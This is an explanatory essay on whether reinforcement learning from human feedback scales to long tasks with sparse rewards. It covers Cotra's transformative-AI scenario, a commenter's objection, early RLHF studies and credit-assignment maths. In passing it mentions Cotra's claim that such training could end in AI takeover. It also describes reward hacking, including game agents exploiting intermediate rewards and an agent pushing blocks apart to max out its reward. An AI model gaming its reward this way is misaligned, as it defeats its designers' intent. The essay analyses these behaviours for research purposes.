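# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback work only on short tasks with frequent feedback, and what would that mean for transformative AI?

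## What is the claim about RLHF, and where does it come from?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what an AI system does, and the system learns to behave in ways that earn better judgements. The method became widely known through chatbots, when companies used it to turn language models, which at first only continue a piece of text, into assistants that follow instructions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a system's objective from people's choices between behaviours, and list later applications in video games, robotics and image generation.

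In 2022 a machine-learning researcher argued that RLHF had succeeded only on short tasks with accurate, frequent feedback, and that scaling up the training would not lead to an AI able to do science on its own.

### Policies, episodes and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system has a policy, a rule that uses what the system currently observes to choose an action or give a probability for each possible action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the strengths of its connections. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward. At each step the system observes something and acts. At some steps it also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier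 ones.

In chess, for example, a step is a move and an episode is a game. The reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, given only when the game ends. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it arrives at few steps or only at the last, while a dense reward arrives at many.

Unlike chess, most tasks have no rules that define success. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what formula could capture it for a household robot or a car in a busy street. The system will optimise whatever formula the designer writes, including any mistakes in it. Some game-playing systems have collected intermediate rewards endlessly without reaching the goal, and others have quit a game early to avoid losing points. Earning high reward in ways the designer did not want is called reward hacking.

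With human feedback, nobody has to write a reward formula. A person only has to recognise the better of two behaviours, even if they couldn't produce either. This is an advantage over learning from demonstrations, because a system that only imitates people struggles to outperform them.

### The three stages of RLHF

The standard recipe for language models begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a range of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. This produces a starting model that behaves roughly like an assistant.

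Next comes the reward model. The starting model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such picks a separate network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score, so that the scores predict which answer a person would choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons:

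P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a news article, and the reward model scores summary A at 2 and summary B at 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts that about 73 of 100 judges would choose A.

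Now suppose the judge actually chooses B. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. Here it is 1.31, whereas it would have been 0.31 if the judge had chosen A. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the error, which raises B's score and lowers A's. Because the model gave B the lower probability, this pushes on the scores about 2.7 times as hard as a choice of A would have.

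Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people could read, so RLHF uses a reward model, which can score attempts that no person has looked at. Kaufmann and colleagues treat this as central to making the method practical, because the system does not have to wait for a human.

In the last stage the language model becomes the policy. Each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, the whole answer is an episode, and the reward model's score arrives when the answer ends. Maximising that score alone goes wrong, because the reward model predicts human judgements well only for answers similar to those that people compared. Far from them it may give high scores to nonsense. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and train the policy to maximise the average of

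r(answer) − β × ln( p(answer) / p₀(answer) )

where p is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the two summaries again, and imagine that they are the only possible answers and that the starting model produced each half the time. With β at 2, training settles on a policy that produces A 62% of the time. With β at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and as β approaches zero the policy produces nothing but A. A strong penalty protects against the reward model's errors, and by the same token it limits how much the policy can learn from the reward.

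### Cotra's scenario

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) considers what would happen if a company pushed this kind of training as far as it would go. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which Cotra describes as coming through an explosion in science and technology. In the training strategy, which Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), a company trains one powerful network by reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. The network is trained to master many hard tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing, games and forecasting.

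The essay illustrates this with an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma wants Alex to do everything a scientist can do from a desk, including searching the internet, writing to colleagues, using design software, writing code and training other models. Alex's input is a computer screen, and its output is keystrokes. It first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning over many episodes in many fields. The reward for a maths puzzle depends on how fast and how nearly correct the answer is. The reward for business advice may depend both on how promising the ideas sound to human evaluators and on what happens when people act on them.

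The whole story depends on an assumption Cotra called "HFDT scales far", which is that larger models and harder tasks will eventually produce systems that advance frontier science autonomously, with no change to the high-level training strategy. Cotra thought this plausible but did not defend it, because the essay's purpose was to argue that such training would probably end in an AI takeover unless people took specific steps to prevent it. Cotra's best guess was a slower and messier path with more division of labour between models. Cotra still put the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years at more than 5%, and thought that the sooner it came, the more likely it was to come in roughly this way. Cotra also acknowledged that HFDT might not work at all, since the necessary model might cost too much, nobody might manage to produce tasks that were hard and varied enough, or the optimisation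 might run into problems.

Cotra expected HFDT to combine human judgements with automatic signals, such as whether a program compiles or how much computation it uses. Evaluators could defer entirely to an automatic score where that made sense, as with the score in a game. Cotra compared this to a boss deciding on an employee's raise largely by looking at sales figures. Cotra listed training on automatic rewards alone as a different approach.

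Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF more narrowly, and their survey covers only methods in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the objective. A model that learns partly from human ratings and partly from automatic tests of its code is clearly a case of HFDT, but it falls outside RLHF in the survey's sense. RLHF in this narrow sense could therefore stall on long tasks without contradicting Cotra's assumption. Equally, a success due entirely to automatic tests is weak evidence about what human feedback can do.

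### PASTA and the objection

Cotra's target for Alex came from a colleague, Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* in August 2021. PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It may be one system or several working together, and Karnofsky thought it might be narrower than artificial general intelligence.

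To illustrate how training could produce such a thing, Karnofsky imagined an AI playing a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would rate how fast science was advancing. Karnofsky called this "wildly impractical" and thought developers would more likely train separate systems for separate roles, including some as judges. One system might assess whether a paper contained original ideas and another whether it contained errors, and the two could then help train a third to write good papers.

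The objection came in the comments beneath Cotra's essay, from a machine-learning PhD student at Cambridge who put the probability of HFDT leading to PASTA at about zero. The student stressed how much PASTA demands, and broke the work of research into ten steps:

1. Read the research literature.
2. Find gaps and open problems in it.
3. Choose one problem.
4. Generate hypotheses that might solve it.
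5. Devise experiments to test the hypotheses.
6. Judge the proposed experiments and select some.
7. Carry them out.
8. Choose a hypothesis in light of the results.
9. Write the paper.
10. Judge how good the paper is.

The student did not doubt that HFDT could automate parts of the research loop, such as drafting papers or running a laboratory robot in a constrained setting. But a system that does only those parts is a research assistant. The student compared it to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which speeds up some research and leaves the rest to people. To accelerate science transformatively, a system would have to complete the whole loop without waiting for human evaluation.

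The student thought five steps would need major breakthroughs, and perhaps general intelligence: generating hypotheses, devising experiments, judging experiments, choosing between hypotheses, and judging the finished paper. The student argued that in all five, people find it hard to give good feedback, rewards are sparse, and episodes may be extremely long. But RLHF had been successful in constrained environments with short episodes and accurate, frequent rewards. The student cited one experiment, ReQueST, in which performance fell as soon as feedback became sparse.

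Judging a proposed experiment is on the list of five, yet an experienced scientist may do it in ten minutes. The episode becomes long only if the reward has to wait until somebody has run the experiment. A company training a model on this step could reward it at once based on an expert's opinion, which keeps the episode short but makes the reward doubtful, or wait for the result, which makes the reward more trustworthy but the episode very long. So a training run need not have long episodes, sparse rewards and poor feedback all at once, but avoiding one may mean accepting another. Judging a paper involves the same choice, between a reviewer's verdict now and the field's verdict in five years. Karnofsky had suggested combining the two by using later citations to train a judge that would then assess originality from the text alone.

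The student also appealed to opinion in the field. Most researchers the student had asked, in universities and at DeepMind and Google Brain, doubted that scaling up existing methods would bring general AI much closer, and surveys suggested that most researchers did not expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years. The student reasoned that if HFDT could produce PASTA, it would probably do so within ten years, so those researchers must expect HFDT to fail. A commenter who worked at OpenAI replied that they had never knowingly met a machine-learning researcher who held the student's view, but admitted that their workplace selected against such people. The exchange settles very little, because each side was reporting on its own acquaintances, and researchers' forecasts probably rest on the same impression of RLHF's record that the student was already offering as evidence.

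### The replies

Other commenters questioned whether present difficulties showed that breakthroughs were needed. One pointed out that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was then only five years old. In 2017 a sceptic could have drawn up a similar list of tasks that language models could not do, and by 2022 the models could do many of them. The student answered that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss any claim that a technology needed a breakthrough. The student added that the original transformer paper had compared a small model with a large one and found the large one much better, so there was evidence from the start that larger models would help. Early work on RLHF offered no comparable sign that size would overcome sparse rewards or long episodes. The commenter then made the more modest claim that breakthroughs might or might not be necessary and,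 if they came, might leave Cotra's general picture intact.

The student has the stronger argument on method. Confidence in scaling would need a measured trend in how performance on longer tasks changes as models and training grow, and an analogy with another technology is a poor substitute. But the lack of a visible trend in 2022 is a reason for uncertainty, which doesn't justify a probability of about zero. A commenter called Xander123 made roughly this complaint, saying that most of the student's evidence was an expectation that hard tasks would stay hard, which is difficult to predict.

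Xander123 also argued that in some fields, especially mathematics, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so poor human evaluation need not hold training back. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but checking a proposed answer takes only a few multiplications. This is a good reply to only part of the objection, because a proof checker, though accurate, may give just one verdict at the end of a very long attempt.

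### Length, density and accuracy

The student's sentence about short episodes and accurate, frequent rewards packs together claims that can be true or false separately.

The claim about length is that RLHF fails when episodes are too long. Length can mean the number of decisions or the amount of time, and an episode is often long in one sense but not the other. A language model chooses thousands of tokens in a few minutes, whereas a biology experiment may involve a few dozen decisions spread over months. Having many decisions makes it harder to work out which of them caused the result, while an episode that lasts months is slow and expensive to repeat even if it involves few decisions.

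The claim about density is that RLHF needs reward at many points in an episode. Taken literally, this was already false of chatbots in 2022, because the reward model scored each answer only once, after perhaps several hundred tokens. The student's point is more plausible if "frequent" means frequent relative to the amount of work, with a score after every page or so rather than after every project.

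The claim about accuracy is that RLHF fails when people cannot reliably tell good work from bad. This claim concerns the human judges more than the learning algorithm, and it can apply to short tasks, since an expert may misjudge a single paragraph of mathematics.

Changing one of these properties can worsen another. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this happening in reward shaping, where designers add intermediate rewards because a signal of success is too sparse. The added rewards make the signal denser but often less accurate, because they reward behaviour that merely tends to accompany success.

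The claim that RLHF has worked only on short tasks with good feedback is also weaker than the claim that it can work only on such tasks. Apart from ReQueST, the student's evidence supported only the weaker claim. It described what researchers had managed by 2022, and researchers begin with short tasks because those are easier to run and judge. Supporting the stronger claim requires a mechanism that makes long tasks disproportionately hard, serious attempts at long tasks that failed, or measurements showing that larger models do not help.

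Even the stronger claim is ambiguous, because what RLHF "can" do depends on which changes are allowed. The student allowed for greater scale and minor improvements to the method. Cotra allowed for larger models and different tasks under the same high-level strategy. Neither specified how big a change in technique would count as a breakthrough. If engineers make long tasks trainable by replacing most of the human judgements with automatic tests, the student could fairly say that RLHF needed something new, and Cotra could reply that the definition of HFDT had always included such tests.

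## What kinds of task did RLHF first succeed on?

The best-known early RLHF experiments only partly fit the student's description of its successes as short episodes with accurate, frequent rewards. In one, people judged clips lasting a second or two, but the system played each video game as one unbroken episode. In others, a language model wrote short pieces of text and received a single score for each.

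### Video games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught systems to play video games and control simulated robots from human judgements alone. The systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so people judged only a small sample of it. A contractor watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare them. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, and used the reward model to train the system, while contractors continued to judge new clips.

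Although people judged whole clips, the reward model scored every timestep. It rated each clip by the sum of its steps' scores, and put the sums for the two clips being compared into the Bradley–Terry formula. If a contractor prefers a racing-game clip of a car overtaking to one of it falling behind, that choice implies only that the first clip's sum should be higher. Over thousands of comparisons, though, the steps that the preferred clips have in common end up with high scores. The system then receives a reward at every step, even though people have looked at less than 1% of its experience.

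On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward formula. The researchers also taught the hopping robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, the system never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. A system that starts by acting at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards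 overtaking, which shaped the reward without a designer having to work out how.

The system was learning to do well over the next several seconds, although by one measure these episodes were extremely long. The researchers hid the end of each game from the system, because an ending gives away information about the goal (if the game stops when you die, dying is probably bad). Each game became in effect one continuous episode, and training ran for 50 million timesteps, or over 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. But the learning algorithm discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps (about seven seconds) away counted for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward half a minute away counted for about 1%.

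The researchers used short clips to save money. When they tried single frames on the robot tasks, the system learned much less from each comparison. It learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame, so they chose roughly the shortest clips that people could follow without losing time working out what was happening. They did not find that judgements of longer behaviour failed.

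### Summaries and instructions

The next experiments began with pretrained language models, already trained to predict the next token in large collections of text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that very little human data was enough to make a model continue a passage in a chosen style, for example with a more positive tone. Summarising went less well, with the models becoming "smart copiers" that lifted text from the original.

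Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, traced part of the trouble to the judges, who had liked copied text and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. They trained their own judges carefully, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often the judges agreed with them. They also used much larger models. The task was to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens, which is two or three sentences. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and then ran a million episodes of reinforcement learning.

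Judges preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries won 43%. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% after a correction for length. The summaries were no longer than in the 2019 work, so length can't explain the improvement over that work. The researchers had changed both the judging and the size of the models.

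In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended RLHF from one task to nearly anything that customers asked of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, such as brainstorming, rewriting or answering questions. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked the system's attempts. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs to learn from, before the researchers discarded ties. Reinforcement learning then took 256,000 episodes. Contractors preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters to the original GPT-3.

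Answers could be up to 1,000 tokens long, but most were probably far shorter. Half of the example answers that contractors wrote for customers' prompts had 39 tokens or fewer.

| Study | Episode | What people judged | Amount of feedback | When reward arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Simulated movement with no early ending | Pairs of 1.5-second clips | 700 comparisons per task | Every step | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
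| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | One continuous game, 50 million steps of training | Pairs of 1.7-second clips | 5,500 comparisons per game | Every step | Substantial learning in most games, failure in Q*bert |
| Stiennon and colleagues | One summary, under 48 tokens | Pairs of whole summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Once, at the end | 61% preferred to human summaries, against 43% for a larger imitator |
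| Ouyang and colleagues | One answer, up to 1,000 tokens | Rankings of 4 to 9 whole answers | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Once, at the end | 85% preferred to GPT-3 |

Between 2017 and 2022, the reward went from every step to once per answer, while the results became more useful. The judgements were also less accurate than the student's description implies. In both language projects, two contractors comparing the same pair agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

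None of these studies varied the length of the task while keeping everything else the same. Stiennon and colleagues found that a larger model learned to write better summaries, which is evidence that scale helps on 48-token episodes but not evidence about 48,000-token episodes. They expected human feedback to be especially important for long text. When a model only imitates people, its small errors can accumulate until the text is unlike its training data, and feedback on the finished text penalises the result.

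### The apple experiment

The student's one example of sparse feedback doing harm came from *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022). A system that learns by trial and error normally has to make a dangerous mistake, such as driving off a cliff, to learn to avoid it. The paper's method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), lets the system make these mistakes in a simulator that is itself a neural network.

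Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying to stay safe. A network learned from their recordings to predict what the screen would show after any sequence of actions. The researchers used this learned simulator to generate clips of behaviour, which people scored, and trained a reward model on the scores. An agent in the arena itself then chose its actions by predicting their results with the simulator and scoring those predictions with the reward model.

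The agent's task was to eat three apples in an arena by moving close to them. Two were in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. An episode lasted at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds. In the main version of the task, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

In the main condition, contractors drew a curve over each clip to show how much reward the agent deserved at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached the nearest visible apple and went negative near the edge. The 700 sketches took ten hours of work. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with three coarse labels: "good" at the moment of eating an apple, "unsafe" near the edge, and "neutral" the rest of the time.

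The agent trained from sketches ate two of the three apples on average, while the agent trained from labels ate barely one, about as many as an agent moving at random.

The student took this as a sign that RLHF breaks down when feedback becomes sparse. Rahtz and colleagues gave a more specific explanation. They had made the first 500 clips by feeding random actions to the simulator, and only about ten showed an apple being eaten. Nearly all the labels were therefore "neutral", and the reward model had only those ten or so clips from which to learn what the task was. A different sample, with a few hundred eaten apples, might have produced a good reward model from the same three labels.

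Another comparison in the same paper is evidence against the broader reading, because it shows that sparse reward did not make the task unlearnable. The researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning agent, with no human feedback, on the true reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for a fall. This reward was just as sparse, and the agent learned to eat all three apples.

With sparse rewards, even in the best case, the standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Falls in a simulated arena do almost no harm, but 900 ruined experiments in a laboratory would be a serious obstacle. The student could fairly use this result to argue that sparse rewards are a problem wherever attempts are slow, dangerous or expensive.

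The standard agent failed for a different reason at a second version of the task, in which the arena contained two blocks and the distance between them determined the agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at the maximum, and mostly ignored the apples. This was reward hacking, caused by an inaccurate reward channel. Only the ReQueST agent trained from sketches could do this version of the task, and the one trained from labels struggled again.

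The comparison between sketches and labels was also uneven. An agent that maximises nearness to an apple should walk up to one and stand there, because eating the apple makes it, and the reward, disappear. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a rule that gave the agent a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which they took to mean that it had just eaten an apple. The bonus was at least 100 times any sketched reward, since the sketches never went above 1. Rahtz and colleagues write that the baselines did not get the bonus because they used true sparse rewards. They list the three-label agent among the baselines, but that reason applies only to the standard agent, so it is unclear whether the three-label agent had the bonus. Either way, the sketch condition had a hand-written detector for eating, while the reward model trained on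 labels had to learn to recognise eating from about ten examples.

The agent's planning method probably widened the gap. It generated 128 random plans, each 100 steps long, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 steps and planned again. If reward comes only from eating, all plans that stop short of an apple score the same, whereas a distance curve gives a slightly higher score to a plan that ends slightly closer. Sparse reward is therefore a severe handicap for a planner that looks less than two seconds ahead, but a smaller one for an algorithm that can learn over many attempts which early moves tend to lead to reward later.

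Dense feedback may also have had a drawback. Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, so a shortage of sketches does not explain why the agent missed the third apple. The agent had to go to a button before it could reach that apple, but the contractors had drawn their curves according to the distance to the nearest visible apple, so the sketches may have given no credit for heading to the button. The standard agent, whose reward was sparse but correct, got the third apple as well as the first two.

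### One answer as one decision

ReQueST's sketches were dense because they gave every frame a reward. RLHF for language models has usually had much sparser rewards, since the reward model scores only the finished answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model applies at every token, but it doesn't measure how good the answer is.

Many researchers go further and treat the whole answer as one action. They call this setting a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each round, a gambler sees some information, picks one machine from a row and gets a payout, which ends the round. For a language model, the information is the prompt, the machines are the possible answers, and the payout is the reward model's score. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training as a bandit environment that presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

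The description is legitimate because nothing happens between one token and the next except that the text gets longer. *Back to Basics* (2024) makes this argument explicitly. When a model chooses a token, the next situation is fully determined, namely the old text plus that token. The model gets no new information from outside, so a series of token choices amounts to one choice of a text. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model chooses that answer with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. Training can work on this one number, and the simplest update changes the model's parameters in proportion to

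(R − b) × ∇ ln p(answer)

where R is the answer's score, b is a baseline such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and ∇ ln p(answer) is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. Because ln p(answer) is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, the same factor R − b multiplies the contribution of every token. If a 40-token answer beats the baseline thanks to one well-chosen fact, training reinforces all 40 tokens. It makes no attempt to find out which of them deserved the credit.

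Kaufmann and colleagues note that this treatment makes feedback sparse, whereas the 2017 method gave a score at each step, which could guide the system toward a good outcome.

Other researchers think the single-decision view leaves out too much. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that it ignores how language models generate text one token at a time, and proposes rewarding individual tokens. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) also treats each token as a separate action. Researchers often combine the two views in practice. Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a bandit, but their learning algorithm also used a value function, a second network that predicts at each token how well the finished answer will score. Tokens that raise the prediction get more of the credit.

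The horizon of a single answer therefore depends on what "horizon" means. It is one if we count the separate occasions on which the system responds to the world, but it is the number of tokens if we count the steps over which training has to spread the credit. The second meaning reflects a real part of training. Because the reward arrives at the end, an otherwise identical algorithm that attributed each reward only to the latest token would leave the starting model's behavior unchanged until the last token, and would treat that token as responsible for the quality of the whole text. Working RLHF spreads credit back over hundreds of tokens, so it already handles long episodes in this sense.

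But writing a 500-token answer is an easier kind of long task than carrying out 500 steps in a laboratory. The argument for treating the answer as one decision relies on each token having a known effect. This no longer holds when a model runs an experiment, because what it should do next depends on a result it could not have known in advance.

It also stops being true in conversation, where the user's next message depends partly on the model's last one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) points out that chatbot developers nevertheless trained each reply as if nothing came after it. This amounts to a discount factor of zero between replies, a decision the paper calls unexplained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that virtually all implementations set the discount factor to 1, but the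 two claims are compatible because the 1 applies to tokens within a reply, all of which share fully in its score.

Knox and colleagues also suggest why such short-sighted training worked so well. The usual theory assumes that people compare two pieces of behaviour by adding up the reward earned in each. Imagine a character on a grid that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Most people would choose the first clip, although the usual theory predicts no preference because the character loses two points in both. They can see where the character is heading. In the second clip it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so it will end up four points worse off.

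If people judge in this way, the reward model learns each action's advantage, which is more useful than its reward. An action's advantage is the total future reward expected from taking it minus the total expected from taking the best available action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every other. A system that picks the action with the highest advantage at each step acts well over the long run without looking ahead, because the judge has already done so. In small grid worlds with simulated judges, Knox and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward. They did not train a language model to test the idea, and their account of chatbots is a new interpretation of existing methods.

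This interpretation matters for the student's objection because it implies that human feedback could break a long task into short ones, if the judge can tell which early steps are promising. A strong chess player can do this for many positions. It is less clear how well a scientist can do it for a half-formed hypothesis, and in that case the difficulty becomes the accuracy of the scientist's judgment rather than the length of the task.

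Early RLHF on language models did have many episodes. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes came in batches of 512, so the model went through 500 rounds of producing answers, having them scored and being updated. Each answer took little computation to write, and the reward model could score it at once. If each episode had been a month-long research project, the same number would have required more than 21,000 years of project time, although many projects could have run in parallel. The student's word "frequent" describes this supply of short attempts much better than the reward within each attempt.

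### What pretraining contributed

The 2017 systems started with random behaviour. That works for a robot whose random movements sometimes carry it forward, but it wouldn't work for writing. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 48-token texts has more than 200 digits, and nearly all of those texts are gibberish. A judge comparing random samples would never see a summary, so the comparisons couldn't teach the model to write one.

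This was a difficulty even in Atari games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains that a system exploring at random often reaches only a small part of a game, and clips from that part look much alike, so a human judge cannot convey much by choosing between them. The ReQueST agent with three labels had the same problem four years later. The 2018 solution was to add demonstrations by human experts. The system first imitated the experts, which took it to more interesting parts of the game, and then used people's comparisons to improve on their play.

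Pretraining serves the same purpose for language models on a much larger scale. Before any reinforcement learning, the models that Stiennon and colleagues used were trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of text, and then trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. Most of their outputs were already readable summaries, so every comparison was informative. The reward model benefited too, because it began as a copy of the same trained network and did not have to learn English from 64,832 comparisons.

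Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining the largest GPT-3 model. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for the reinforcement learning and 3,640 for the pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations per second.

InstructGPT's behaviour also suggests that most of its abilities came from pretraining. It could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although the human feedback was about 96% English and included very little code. The original GPT-3 could also do these things, but needed more careful prompting. Reinforcement learning damaged some existing skills, such as translating from French and answering questions about a passage. The researchers repaired most of the damage by mixing next-token prediction back into training, with eight pretraining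 examples for every episode of reinforcement learning.

Early RLHF mainly made a language model more likely to do things it could already do some of the time. For RLHF to work on a longer task, the starting model must sometimes complete the task, or at least produce attempts that differ enough for a judge to rank them usefully. No language model of 2022 could carry out a research project even occasionally, which could explain why RLHF had not succeeded on long tasks by then, even if the method itself has no such limit. Cotra's scenario allowed for the need for a capable starting model, since Alex is trained by prediction and imitation before reinforcement learning begins.

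## Why do longer episodes and rarer rewards make learning harder?

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ in quality and a way to tell which actions caused the differences. Both are harder to get when episodes are long and the only reward comes at the end, even if that reward is perfectly accurate.

### Sharing one reward among many steps

Suppose an agent takes H steps and receives one reward R at the end. The simplest learning rule changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

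(R − b) × [ ∇ ln p(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ ln p(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ ln p(a_H | s_H) ]

where s₁ is what the agent observes at the first step, a₁ is the action it takes, p(a₁ | s₁) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, and b is the baseline. This is the rule for a single written answer, extended to an agent that observes something new before each action. Averaged over enough episodes, it gives the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which researchers call the policy gradient. An estimate from a few episodes can be far off, because the same R − b multiplies every step's term, including the terms for steps that had nothing to do with the result.

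A small example shows how the error grows. An agent makes H unrelated decisions, each between a right and a wrong option, and starts by choosing at random. The final reward R is the number of right choices, and the baseline b is H/2. For the parameter that controls the first decision, ∇ ln p is +½ if the agent chose right and −½ if it chose wrong. R − b is the sum of +½ for each right choice and −½ for each wrong one. When the two are multiplied, the first decision always contributes +¼, which is the correct push towards the right option. The other H − 1 decisions add a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of ¼ × √(H − 1).

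With two decisions the noise is as large as the signal, and with 101 it is ten times as large. Averaging over N episodes divides the noise by √N, so the agent with 101 decisions needs 100 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. An agent with 10,001 decisions needs 10,000 episodes, each about 100 times as long. If the agent instead received a separate reward for each decision, every episode would give exactly +¼, with no noise.

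Noise does not always grow at this rate. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the steps' terms vary together and on which episodes the policy produces. For example, if only three of 100 steps affect the result, learning those three is about as noisy as learning a three-step task.

The baseline matters more in long episodes because an agent's prospects change along the way. Many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline for every step of every attempt. Suppose a coding agent starts with a 50% chance of success, deletes an important file at step 5, which cuts its chance to 10%, then works sensibly but fails. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, training discourages each of the sensible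 later steps with a weight of −0.5. A value function that reflected the damage would give those steps a baseline of 0.1, so training would discourage them only a fifth as much. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies this fixed baseline as one reason why GRPO works well on single-turn mathematics but can be unstable in long episodes with tools. Another reason is that feedback from tools can lead an agent to produce unlikely tokens, such as meaningless repetitions. These can cause disproportionately large updates because the rule uses the logarithm of the probability.

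### Finding a success to learn from

Averaging over many attempts can remove noise if some succeed and others fail, but it doesn't help when every attempt fails. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the task. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a batch of 64 attempts contains a success only about a third of the time. In the other batches, every reward is zero, so the average is also zero, R − b is zero for every attempt, and the policy does not change.

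| Reliability per step | 100-step attempts that succeed | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Task length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.2% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 0.6% | 32% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | Almost certain | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | Almost certain | 693 steps |

At 99% per step, a typical batch has 23 successes and 41 failures, which is plenty to learn from. A modest improvement in the starting model can therefore turn a useless reward into a good one, with no change to the algorithm or the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* similarly argues that small gains in a finished model's accuracy per step compound, letting it complete much longer tasks. In experiments that gave models the necessary knowledge and a plan, so that they only had to carry out the plan, larger models executed far more turns correctly.

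The student complained that early RLHF research offered no sign that larger models would overcome long episodes. Larger models can help indirectly, by succeeding often enough for training to use those successes. But the chances of success at each step multiply, so results on short tasks are a poor guide to long ones. An agent that is 90% reliable per step completes 43% of eight-step tasks and 3% of 32-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 attempts by nine models and found that success fell as tasks lengthened wherever the task was non-trivial for the model. Results at short lengths did little to predict how low success would fall.

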